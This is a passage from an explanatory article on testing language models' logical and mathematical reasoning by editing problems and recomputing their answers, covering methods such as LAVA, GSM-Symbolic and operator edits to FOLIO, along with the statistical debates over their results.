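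Newer models have been tested on related kinds of inference, such as *syllogisms*, which draw a conclusion from two statements. Many syllogisms depend on monotonicity. For example, "all dogs are mammals" and "all mammals breathe" imply "all dogs breathe", which replaces "mammals" in the first statement with the broader "things that breathe". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged more than 95% correctly, and five scored below 70%. Leading models have improved since then, so they probably handle single-word replacements well, but syllogisms are only indirect evidence of that.

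For negation, a tester can calculate the label exactly. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, paired statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" with claims such as "John visited PlaceA". Let *pᵢ* be +1 if statement *i* is affirmative and −1 if it is negative, and let *p_c* be the same for the claim. Let *mᵢ* be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The label depends on

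r = Σᵢ mᵢ pᵢ p_c,

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. At most one statement may match the claim. The formula also requires proper names, since "someone visited PlaceA" and "someone did not visit PlaceA" can both be true.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 98.9% when each claim came with one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones. But when the events did not match and the correct answer was therefore "unknown", four of the seven small models tested scored below 60%.

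Even much older models can learn these patterns. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that models of BERT's generation exceed 99% on several negation tests after training on the tests' own training data. The low scores of 2019 therefore had more to do with the models' training data than with what such networks can represent. The near-perfect scores may, though, reflect the narrow format of the tests. The form of a question can matter a great deal. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B could identify the words a negation covers. The model was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the words, but only 32.6% of the time when it had to give the last one.

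### Editing one step of a question

Single-word rules don't reach questions that need several steps of reasoning. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2022), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, split such a question into its steps, edit one step, and turn the result back into a question. Suppose a match report accompanies the question "How many field goals of over 40 yards did Smith kick?" The steps are:

1. Find the field goals that Smith kicked.
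2. Keep those of over 40 yards.
3. Count them.

If the tester changes step 3 to "find the longest", the new question is how long Smith's longest field goal of over 40 yards was. A program can compute the answer from the lengths found in step 2, but not from the original answer alone, such as 2.

Some edits limit the possible answers even when the program cannot compute the new one. Removing step 2 gives "How many field goals did Smith kick?", and the new count must be at least 2. A model that answers 2 to the first question and 1 to the second has made at least one mistake.

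Geva and colleagues derived thousands of questions from three reading-comprehension test sets. The models they tested, all from 2022 or earlier, did much worse on these than on the original questions. The edit to the steps is exact, but a trained language model writes the final question, so a wording error can make the computed answer wrong for that question. Translating edited logical formulas back into English carries the same risk.

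### Rules without a calculation

An earlier and looser approach relies on the tester's judgement of how a change should affect the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. An *invariance test* makes a change that is meant to leave the correct answer the same, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. A *directional test* makes a change that should shift the answer in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive.

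These tests are easy to write, and they can be used for tasks that have no formal rules. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. However, no calculation confirms that the expected answer is right. Changing the city does not affect the sentiment of "my flight to Boston was late", but it could affect the sentiment of a joke about a city's reputation.

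In their 2025 study, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests of such relations on three language models, using 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue. That is too many derived inputs to inspect by hand, so some violations will be false alarms, in which the edit changed the correct answer and the model was right to change its own.

Even a low rate of bad edits can produce a high rate of false alarms. Suppose a rule that should preserve the answer changes it in 5 of 100 cases. A model answers those five correctly but wrongly changes its answer in 3 of the other 95. The tester sees eight violations, five of which are false alarms. If a better model makes only one such mistake, five of its six violations are false alarms, so a rule that works well enough on weak models can be misleading on strong ones.

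### When a language model rewrites the seed

Fixed rules often produce clumsy or unusable text. For example, in a multiple-choice question about which kind of business three people should form to raise money by selling shares to the public, the correct answer is a corporation. If a rule inserts "not", so that the question becomes which kind they should not form, the other three options are all correct.

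If adding "not" to a multiple-choice question leaves more than one correct answer, a language model can repair the question by writing new options. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three of the four options can sell shares to the public, which leaves one correct answer to the negated question. But the label then depends on the model's knowledge of company law rather than on the rule about "not". In an earlier project that used language models to write such variants, only 46% passed quality control.

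SAGE trains one small model to write variants and another to check them. The checker accepts a variant if it follows the requested type of change, has the right label and has exactly one correct answer. Its accuracy was 90.2%, but the published scores imply that about 86% of the variants in its test were valid, so accepting every variant would have been about 86% accurate. The scores also imply that the checker accepted roughly a third of the invalid variants.

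The writing model was then trained on the checker's verdicts, which rewards variants that the checker wrongly accepts as well as good questions. The checker accepted 91.8% of the model's variants. Human reviewers found 86.6% of the 350 variants they reviewed valid. At that rate, about 2,250 of the 16,800 questions in the finished set would be faulty. The hardest variants to write were those that change the scenario so that a different option is correct, and the checker accepted only 56% of these attempts.

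Faulty questions matter more when the drop in score is small. One version of Qwen3.5 fell 34.2 points, from 71.8% on the original questions to 37.6% on the variants, and faulty questions could explain at most about 13 of those points. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell only 8.5 points, from 74.2% to 65.7%, and faulty questions could in principle explain the whole drop.

### Checking that the meaning survived

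Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models that classify film reviews, news and software issues. They removed words to find the one that most influenced the model's answer. A larger language model then toned that word down (changing "superb" to "good", for example), deleted it, or added a distracting word.

To decide whether a variant *x′* kept the meaning of its seed *x*, a third model estimated the probability that each implies the other. The score is the lower of the two:

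M(x, x′) = min(P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x)).

A second check rejected variants that had become much less fluent.

This score is an awkward fit because of monotonicity. "The acting was superb" implies "the acting was good", but not the reverse, so strictly requiring implication both ways would reject a sound test of sentiment. The researchers set the threshold at only 0.08, which also lets through doubtful cases. In one of their examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The variant scores 0.65 and passes both checks, although many readers would no longer call the review positive.

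The checks removed most apparent failures, but some of those they removed were real. When a rule deleted the most influential word from film reviews, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, changed its answer for 17.57% of variants. Only 1.71% of variants both changed the answer and passed the checks. According to human judgements, 179 of the 189 variants that passed the meaning check (94.7%) had kept their label, but 66 of the 108 that it rejected had also kept theirs.

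The human judgements also distinguish wrong labels from bad English. In this table, a variant is "valid" only if it kept its label and read naturally.

| How the variant was made | Kept its label | Read naturally | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model tones down or deletes a word | 89.8% | 95.5% | 74.1% |
| Language model adds a distracting word | 78.1% | 77.0% | 41.3% |
| Rule deletes a word | 73.7% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
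| Rule inserts a word at random | 81.0% | 21.7% | 8.6% |

The language model's largest advantage was fluency. Random insertion made most sentences unnatural, but it kept the label slightly more often than the language model did when adding a word.

The 94.7% precision covers all the variants that passed the meaning check, not just those that changed a model's answer, so it doesn't measure the share of reported failures that were real. About 5% of the passing variants had a changed label, and verified failures were about as rare, at 4.27% of the variants in which the language model toned down or deleted a word. A classifier that made no mistakes could produce failures at a similar rate, because its answer would correctly change whenever the label did. People would have to inspect the failures to find the share that were false alarms.

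## Editing a logic problem and recomputing its answer

When a tester edits a logic problem, a solver can compute the new correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether the old label still holds. Suppose a problem states that the red book is to the left of the blue book and the blue book is to the left of the green book, and asks which book is leftmost. The tester takes five steps:

1. **Symbolic form:** write the statements as red < blue and blue < green.
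2. **Edit:** change red < blue to red > blue.
3. **Solver:** find every order that fits. There are two: blue, red, green and blue, green, red.
4. **New label:** blue is leftmost in both, so the answer changes from red to blue.
5. **English:** write "The red book is to the right of the blue book."

The solver also detects when an edit leaves a question without a single answer. This would have happened here if the problem had asked for the rightmost book, and the tester would have discarded the edited version. However, the solver works only from the formulas, so the label is wrong if they don't match the English.

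### LAVA's three edits

Gaskell and colleagues built a program called LAVA around these steps in 2022. Their seeds came from RuleTakers, a collection of synthetic puzzles like the one about Mark and John. The creators of RuleTakers wrote each puzzle in logic and generated the English from templates, so LAVA starts with an exact symbolic form. It can make three edits:

- negate the question;
- delete a fact or a rule;
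- replace a fact with a rule that has the same effect. If the list includes "Fiona is blue" and "Dave is smart", LAVA can replace the second with "If Fiona is blue then Dave is smart".

On its own, negating the question reverses the label, and replacing a fact preserves it. The effect of a deletion depends on the rest of the list. Edits can also interact. For example, if LAVA also deletes "Fiona is blue", the new rule no longer makes Dave smart. LAVA therefore applies the same edits to the logic and passes the edited version to ProbLog, a solver for logic programs. ProbLog fails on fewer than 2% of edited puzzles, because some of their statements depend in a circle on one another being false. The researchers counted these puzzles as failed attacks.

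In one successful attack, the original list stated that Dave was big, and the question was whether Dave was not big, so the answer was false. LAVA changed the question to whether Dave was big. It also replaced the fact with the rule "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big" and deleted the facts that Fiona was round and Charlie was furry. Nothing then established that Dave was big, so the answer was still false under the closed-world assumption, but the model answered true. Gaskell and colleagues noticed that models often made this mistake when the statement in question appeared in the "if" part of a rule, as it did here in another new rule that began "If Fiona is round and Dave is big".

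### How LAVA learns which edits to make

A neural network, the attacker, chooses the edits. For a list of *N* sentences it produces 2*N* + 1 probabilities: one for deleting each sentence, one for replacing each sentence and one for negating the question. LAVA draws a set of edits from these probabilities, and the solver labels the result. The attacker's training aims to raise the average value of

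log p(ŷ | q′, c′),

where *q′* is the edited question, *c′* is the edited list and ŷ is the wrong answer, meaning the opposite of the solver's label. The value is higher when the tested model gives the wrong answer more probability.

The training method, REINFORCE, compares each result with a running average of earlier ones. If a set of edits does better than the average, REINFORCE makes the attacker more likely to choose it again. Training requires the tested model's probabilities and the recomputed label, but not the model's gradients. With the old label, the attacker would earn a reward whenever the model correctly changed its answer, so it would learn to delete facts the answer depends on.

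### Recomputed labels and apparent failures

Gaskell and colleagues compared LAVA with two methods that replace words with synonyms. HotFlip succeeded 81% of the time and TextFooler 84% when judged by the old labels. These rates fell to 22% and 10% after the solver recomputed the labels. In most of the apparent successes, the model had correctly answered a changed problem. The size of the drop depends on words being read literally in this task.

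HotFlip originally used gradients to choose its substitutions, but the variant in this comparison tried them by brute force. The experiment therefore doesn't show how LAVA compares with gradient-based attacks.

All the attacks in the table targeted RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that scored 99.3% on the unedited puzzles after training on RuleTakers. The overlap score is 100 when the edited puzzle has exactly the same sentences as its seed.

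| Attack | Success with recomputed labels | Overlap with seed |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.1% | 88.9 |
| LAVA's edits, chosen at random | 10.4% | 66.9 |
| HotFlip variant | 21.5% | 94.5 |
| LAVA | 28.6% | 67.6 |

Choosing randomly among the same edits succeeded about a third as often, so much of LAVA's success came from learning which edits to make. But LAVA also changed far more of each puzzle than the synonym methods did. Its edits often made puzzles take longer to solve, and this extra difficulty may have caused some of the errors.

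LAVA succeeded on 19.3% of puzzles whose proof used one sentence from the list and 47.4% of those whose proof used three or more. In a fifth of the puzzles, no fact or rule matched the question. LAVA never succeeded on these because it could not write a sentence connecting the question to the facts and rules.

LAVA also could not create rules with variables, such as "someone" and "they", because its replacement rules mention only the particular people in the listed facts. Gaskell and colleagues saw signs of further weaknesses with such rules, but LAVA could not test for them. The model had trouble distinguishing "If someone is happy then they like John" from "If someone is happy then Anne likes John".

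Further training on edited puzzles raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on them from 71.4% to 96.9%. The researchers had made those puzzles to fool the earlier version of the model, so a newly trained attacker might still have found weaknesses.

### Changing operators in existing test sets

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, apply the method to three established test sets, each with its own solver:

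- **FOLIO** gives a short story and a conclusion, which may be true, false or unknown. The solver is Prover9, which searches for proofs.
- **Logical Deduction** asks about the order of objects. The solver is a program that finds orders satisfying all the constraints.
- **AR-LSAT** contains puzzles from the US law school admission test. The solver is Z3, which handles both logic and arithmetic.

The edits change *operators*, the parts of a formula that connect or compare other parts. In FOLIO and AR-LSAT, the edits turn "or" into "and", switch between "or" and "one or the other but not both", or remove "not". In Logical Deduction, they swap "less than" with "greater than" and "equal" with "not equal". Gemini 2.5 Flash then revises the original English sentence to match the new formula.

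In one experiment, the researchers accumulated edits that left the final answer unchanged. Average accuracy barely moved. Gemma3-27B, an open model from 2025, answered 95 of 117 FOLIO problems correctly before the edits and 96 after one edit. Individual results changed more often, which the researchers measured with a *flip rate*:

flip rate = (wrong to right + right to wrong) / all edited problems.

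Only 68 of the 117 problems allowed a suitable edit. Gemma's result flipped on 11 of them (16%). The total rose by one, so six must have changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. The average also obscures changes because it includes the original result for any problem that allows no further edit. After two edits, only 26 of the 117 results came from edited problems, and seven of those had flipped.

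Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, classify such instability as a robustness problem, which can exist even when a model performs adequately overall. Its severity in strong models varied by task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons before answering, had a flip rate of at most 0.8% on Logical Deduction, but 19.2% on FOLIO after two edits and 23.1% on AR-LSAT after three. The last two rates represent only five and six flips, each out of 26 problems.

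### When the correct answer changes

The second experiment applied one edit at a time and included edits that changed the answer. Single edits make causes easier to identify. An example in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) combines two edits. It merges "green people are cold" and "blue people are cold" into one equivalent rule, and it deletes the rule that young people are nice. The deletion alone is why "Anne is nice" no longer follows.

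On FOLIO, most models did much worse when the edit changed the answer. The table shows average accuracy before and after one edit, and how often each model gave the old answer when it was no longer correct. FOLIO has three possible answers, so a model whose errors were split evenly between the two wrong ones would give the old answer in half of its errors. The last column shows how often that would happen, calculated from the accuracy after answer-changing edits.

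| Model | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Gave old answer | Half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 76.5% → 80.0% | 80.0% → 56.7% | 27.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 79.4% → 85.3% | 74.0% → 58.0% | 29.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% → 88.1% | 94.0% → 71.3% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 70.6% → 70.1% | 58.0% → 53.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |

Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that models may be relying on patterns learned from the original questions and answers. Gemma3-27B's score fell by 23 points, a large drop, but its use of old answers is weak evidence of memory. It gave the old answer to 19 of 69 edited problems, where about 15 would be expected if its errors were split evenly among the wrong answers. On Logical Deduction, about half of its errors were also the old answer, which is stronger evidence because many of those problems have more than three options.

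A model can also give the old answer because it overlooked the edit, even if it has never seen the original problem. The new problem may also be harder, as the researchers acknowledge. An edit that breaks a proof can change the answer from "true" to "unknown", and Doan and colleagues found in their tests of negation that some small models handle "unknown" poorly.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied memory more directly by training models on puzzles and then editing those same puzzles. In a knights and knaves puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies. If *Bᵢ* means that person *i* is truthful and *Sᵢ* is that person's statement, a solution must satisfy

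(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N).

Suppose Ann says "Bob is a liar" and Bob says "We are both truthful". The only solution is that Ann is truthful and Bob is a liar. If Bob's statement becomes "At least one of us is a liar", the solution reverses. If Bob's statement becomes "Ann is a liar", there are two solutions and the puzzle is no longer usable. The researchers' program replaces a statement or part of one, solves the puzzle again and keeps the edit only if the solution has changed.

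They defined a memorisation score as

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the edit) / all puzzles.

For two 2024-era models trained on the puzzles, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the score reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Inconsistency alone could not easily produce so high a score. If a model solves each version of a puzzle independently with probability *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. The models also got better at puzzles they had not seen, so they were learning to solve puzzles as well as remembering answers.

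A model's written reasoning can help distinguish recall from careless reading. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, worked out the new answers by hand rather than with a solver, and tested eleven models. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often reproducing a familiar solution that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports the same behaviour on famous puzzles that researchers had edited to make the answer obvious. Some of the wrong solutions matched the original puzzle's solution almost exactly, which would be unlikely if the model had only overlooked a word.

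Newer models also often keep their answers when a question changes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), negating the questions changed 48.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers and 60.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Some unchanged answers were correct, because a model that wrongly names Tom as someone's brother can correctly give the same name when asked who is *not* that person's brother. GPT-5.6 Luna had answered only 52.3% of the original questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 54.3%.

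### The same answer to a different problem

An edit that leaves the final answer unchanged can still create a different problem. If red is the leftmost of three books and blue is to the left of green, the order is red, blue, green. Reversing the second statement changes the order to red, green, blue, but the leftmost book is still red. The solver accepts this edit if the question is about the leftmost book, even though the new statement contradicts the old one.

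An edit can also change a problem's difficulty. Suppose Ana is at home or at the office, and people in either place can answer the phone. To conclude that Ana can answer, a model has to consider both places. If "or" becomes "and", one place is enough, so the proof is shorter. The new sentence also puts Ana in two places at once, which is normally impossible and might confuse a model that relies on ordinary knowledge.

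Some operator edits leave a problem logically unchanged. In one example, Thatikonda and colleagues add "but not both" to the end of "the eighth composition performed is either L or H". If the compositions are performed one at a time, L and H could not both be eighth anyway.

A flip rate that combines these cases does not measure sensitivity to wording alone. Proof length could help separate the cases, but it changed in only 15 of the FOLIO problems for which the researchers could measure it. Larger changes in proof length tended to accompany flips in only one of the Gemma models. These data are too sparse to show how much difficulty affects the flip rate.

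Logically equivalent rewrites avoid part of this doubt because they preserve everything that follows from the problem. For example, "if it rains, the match stops" can be rewritten as its *contrapositive*, "if the match does not stop, it is not raining". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewrites, along with negations that should reverse the answer, on 350 families of problems. The table gives accuracy on the original problems and the share of families in which a model was consistent across all versions.

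| Model | Accuracy on originals | Consistent families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no extended reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Extended reasoning greatly improved the smaller model's consistency but not the larger one's. GPT-5.4-mini was weakest on contrapositives, with 72.4% consistency before extended reasoning and 94.5% after. Family consistency is a strict measure. With about five questions per family, a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all five right in only 86% of families.

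A solver can also check more than the final answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer et al., 2026) tested whether models could tell if a list of either-or statements could all be true together. A model that said yes also had to give true and false values that satisfied every statement. On one type of problem with 50 statements, GPT-OSS-120B correctly said yes every time, but only 8.3% of its assignments worked.

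### Flips that happen without an edit

A model may answer the same problem differently when asked twice. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance that the result flips between two runs is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.9, that is 18%, slightly more than Gemma3-27B's flip rate after one FOLIO edit.

Real models are nearly certain on some problems and unreliable on others, so the actual rate would usually be lower than the one calculated here from average accuracy. But repeated runs alone might produce Gemma's six improvements and five failures, since random flips tend to balance. An edit that made problems harder should cause more failures than improvements.

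Thatikonda and colleagues do not report flip rates for repeated runs of the unedited problems, and their significance tests don't account for variation between runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only significant flip rate was six in 26 on AR-LSAT, with a p-value of 0.04, which is the value obtained by comparing that rate with a fixed rate of 10%.

A model can give different answers to the same input even at settings that should make it deterministic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models set to always choose the most probable next word. Changing the hardware or batch size changed the rounding errors, which could change the choice between two almost equally probable words and so alter the rest of the answer. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these setups. In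 *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models grading other models' answers changed their verdicts in 2.8% and 7.9% of repeats at the least random setting.

Other evidence suggests that variation between identical runs explains only some flips. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on tasks that require calling software tools. One small Llama model's scores varied about 58 times as much across rewordings that kept a prompt's meaning as across identical runs, and another model's varied about 11 times as much.

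*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model's answers matched across equivalent versions of a logic problem and across repeated runs of the same version. GPT-5's answers matched on 92.9% of equivalent pairs and 97.0% of repeats, while GPT-5-mini's matched on 68.5% and 78.9%. Rewriting the problems therefore increased disagreement in both models, but about two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's disagreement on equivalent pairs would have appeared without any edit.

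A tester can separate the effect of an edit from random variation in the model's output by running each version several times. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) used ten runs per version in its tests with more random output, and compared the counts using Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the edit had no effect. If a model solves the original nine times and the edited version six times, the probability is about 0.30, so the edit may have done nothing. If it solves the edited version only three times, the probability is about 0.02. With hundreds of edits, some results this extreme will occur by chance, so the tester needs a stricter threshold.

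A fair test of operator edits would also include sentences that a language model had reworded without changing their logic, because repeated runs don't measure the effect of rewording. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) found that flip rates often exceeded 20% even for changes to the question rated as having zero strength.

### Errors on the way into and out of logic

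Solvers can give wrong labels when the seed's formulas do not match its English. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 entries (each a whole story or a single conclusion) from FOLIO's validation set by hand and found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of them. Z3's answer differed from the published label 18% of the time, mostly because of faulty formulas, and 8.4% of the published labels were wrong.

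*TANSAR* (2026) reports better agreement, with its solver matching the published label on 187 (94.0%) of the 199 FOLIO problems it could read. The two projects used different solvers and may have treated malformed formulas differently.

A solver's answer can match the published label on the seed problem and still be wrong after an edit. Suppose that in a story, employees with a car or a bicycle get a parking pass, and Ana has both. The formula mistakenly uses "car *and* bicycle". Ana gets a pass under either rule, so the solver's answer matches the published label. If a tester then deletes the fact that Ana has a bicycle, the English still implies that she gets a pass, but the solver returns "unknown", so a model that reads the English correctly would fail the test.

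This could exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of edits in Thatikonda and colleagues' study. When an edit preserves the answer, the label still matches the one a person gave the original problem. When it changes the answer, the new label comes entirely from the formulas. The researchers used only 117 FOLIO problems and had corrected the formulas in about 10% of them, so the 42.5% error rate does not apply directly. But a formula can run through the solver without errors and still misstate the English.

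In their human check of the translation back into English, three annotators reviewed 90 revised sentences, and the majority accepted 89. The one rejected sentence came from a formula that had misrepresented the original English. Errors in this final translation are too rare to explain Gemma3-27B's 23-point fall, which would take about 16 wrong labels among the 69 edited problems. The check did not measure how many problems had faulty formulas elsewhere.

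An English sentence can also be ambiguous when its formula is not. "Tea or coffee" may or may not allow both, so an edit that switches from one meaning to the other can produce a sentence that some readers still take the old way. Brunello and colleagues found more than one defensible reading in 17.8% of the FOLIO entries.

Even a faithful translation can make a problem harder to read. Es-sebbani and colleagues wrote the same kinds of logic problems in two ways. Fixed templates produced sentences such as "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team", while a language model turned each statement into a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story. A model then checked that each paragraph still expressed the original statement, and the program used a template after three failed attempts. Accuracy was about 25 points lower on the stories than on the template versions. An operator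 edit that also turns a plain sentence into a story could therefore cause errors unrelated to the operator.

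## Generating variants of a problem from a template

A *symbolic template* is a solved problem in which blanks replace the names and numbers and a formula replaces the answer. A person works out the solution once, and a program can then fill in the blanks and calculate the correct answer for as many variants as the tester wants, without running a solver each time.

Testers mostly use templates to check for memorised answers. Popular sets of mathematics problems are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answer 30 can get the original question right without calculating anything, but it will fail if new numbers change the answer to 42.

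### From a solved problem to a formula

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, into templates. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reprints one. The task is to work out how long a cook will take to peel and sauté TOTAL shrimps if she can peel N1 a minute and sauté N2 in T minutes.

- **Variables:** N1 runs from 4 to 15, N2 from 20 to 50 in steps of five, T from 5 to 20, and TOTAL from 60 to 200 in steps of ten. The cook's name and the food also vary.
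- **Conditions:** TOTAL must be divisible by N1 and by N2.
- **Answer:** TOTAL/N1 + (TOTAL/N2) · T.

The first term is the peeling time, and the second is the number of batches multiplied by the minutes per batch. Suppose N1 is 6, N2 is 30, T is 10 and TOTAL is 60. Peeling takes 10 minutes and two batches take 20, so the answer is 30 minutes. If the four values are instead 10, 25, 8 and 100, peeling still takes 10 minutes, but four batches take 32, so the answer is 42 minutes.

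Without the condition on N2, the formula can give a wrong answer. If the cook sautés 100 shrimps in batches of 30, the formula gives 3⅓ batches, or 33⅓ minutes at ten minutes each. But the last batch takes ten minutes even if the pan is mostly empty, so she needs 40 minutes. The condition on N1 is only for convenience. Peeling 100 shrimps at 6 a minute does take 16⅔ minutes, but a model that rounds this to 16.67 would fail a test that requires an exact match.

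The ranges allow 20,160 choices of the four numbers, but only 2,096 meet both conditions. To get enough variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues widened some ranges beyond the values typical of the original problems, a choice that later drew criticism.

### What GSM-Symbolic found

The researchers generated 50 variants from each template and arranged them into 50 sets of 100 questions, with one variant of every original problem in each set. A program checked that the original numbers met each template's conditions and gave the original answer. People reviewed ten variants per template and any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

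The table shows five of the 25 models tested, all of which were from 2024 or earlier. The last two columns are for harder versions of the templates, which add either two relevant clauses or one irrelevant clause.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
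| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although every set required the same reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

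Average scores stayed closer to those on the original problems when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. This doesn't rule out memorised answers, because changing a name doesn't change the answer, so a model that has memorised it will still be correct.

### How much is sampling noise?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that much of the variation was unsurprising. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of *n* questions has a standard deviation of

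√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If every question were equally difficult and each result were independent, Gemma2-9B's scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, given *p* = 0.791 and *n* = 100. Fifty such scores would typically span about 18 points. The actual standard deviation was smaller, at 3.0 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve every variant of it, so there should be almost no variation. They have a point, since a model that solved every variant of 79 templates and failed every variant of the other 21 would score 79% on every set. The variation in Gemma2-9B's scores therefore shows that it solved some variants of a problem and failed others, but not why, because occasional arithmetic slips would also make the scores vary.

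The drop in average accuracy is also uncertain, because each model's original score comes from only 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's 87 correct answers are consistent with a true accuracy from about 79% to 92%, a range that just includes its 79.1% on the variants. Using Fisher's exact test, Ivanova and colleagues found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant differences for nearly all the models whose scores they tested, but their test treated the original score as exact. They acknowledged that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

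Two of the four significant differences may come from an error in the published table. Gemma-7B scored 50% on the original questions and its instruction-tuned version scored 33%, yet the table gives both 25.6% on the variants, with the same standard deviation. The two versions of Llama3-8B, one of which was the model that improved, also share a score and a standard deviation.

Fisher's test ignores the fact that the variants come from the same 100 problems as the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that takes this into account:

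log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* · *v* + *u*ₜ

Here *v* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, *u*ₜ represents how easy template *t* is, and *b* shows whether variants are harder than originals from the same template. *b* was significant for eight of the 20 models, when about one would be expected by chance, so the effect was real but limited to a minority of the models. The original version of Gemma-7B was not among the eight.

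### Larger numbers

Accuracy can also drop because the new numbers are harder to work with. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one published template could not generate the problem it was based on. In the original problem, a child has 14 bouncy balls, but the template allowed only values from 85 to 200. The total number of toys was 62 in the original and at least 100 in the template.

They measured how accurately two small models added numbers of different sizes, and used the results to estimate the effect of these ranges. With ranges closer to the original values, Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in the problem right 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the published ranges. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. Both estimates are based on a single template.

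Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for the variants. But if a problem needs four calculations, those rates imply that 95.7% of the GSM8K solutions and 93.4% of the variant solutions would be free of arithmetic errors. That would account for 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop.

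Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set and confirmed that the variants tend to contain larger whole numbers. They scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

The cooking problem scores 5.0 with the numbers 6, 30, 10 and 60, and 5.3 with 10, 25, 8 and 100. When this score was adjusted for, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. In another test, the models were asked to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. Phi-2's drop then disappeared, so it had probably been choosing the right operations but miscalculating the results.

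The researchers found no explanation for the performance drops in Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B other than patterns learned from the training data. Both models' performance dropped only when the prompt used its original wording. Templates work best for detecting memorised answers when the new numbers are no harder than the old ones. A tester can also count how often the model gives the old answer to a new variant, since poor arithmetic would rarely produce that answer.

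### A clause that should not matter

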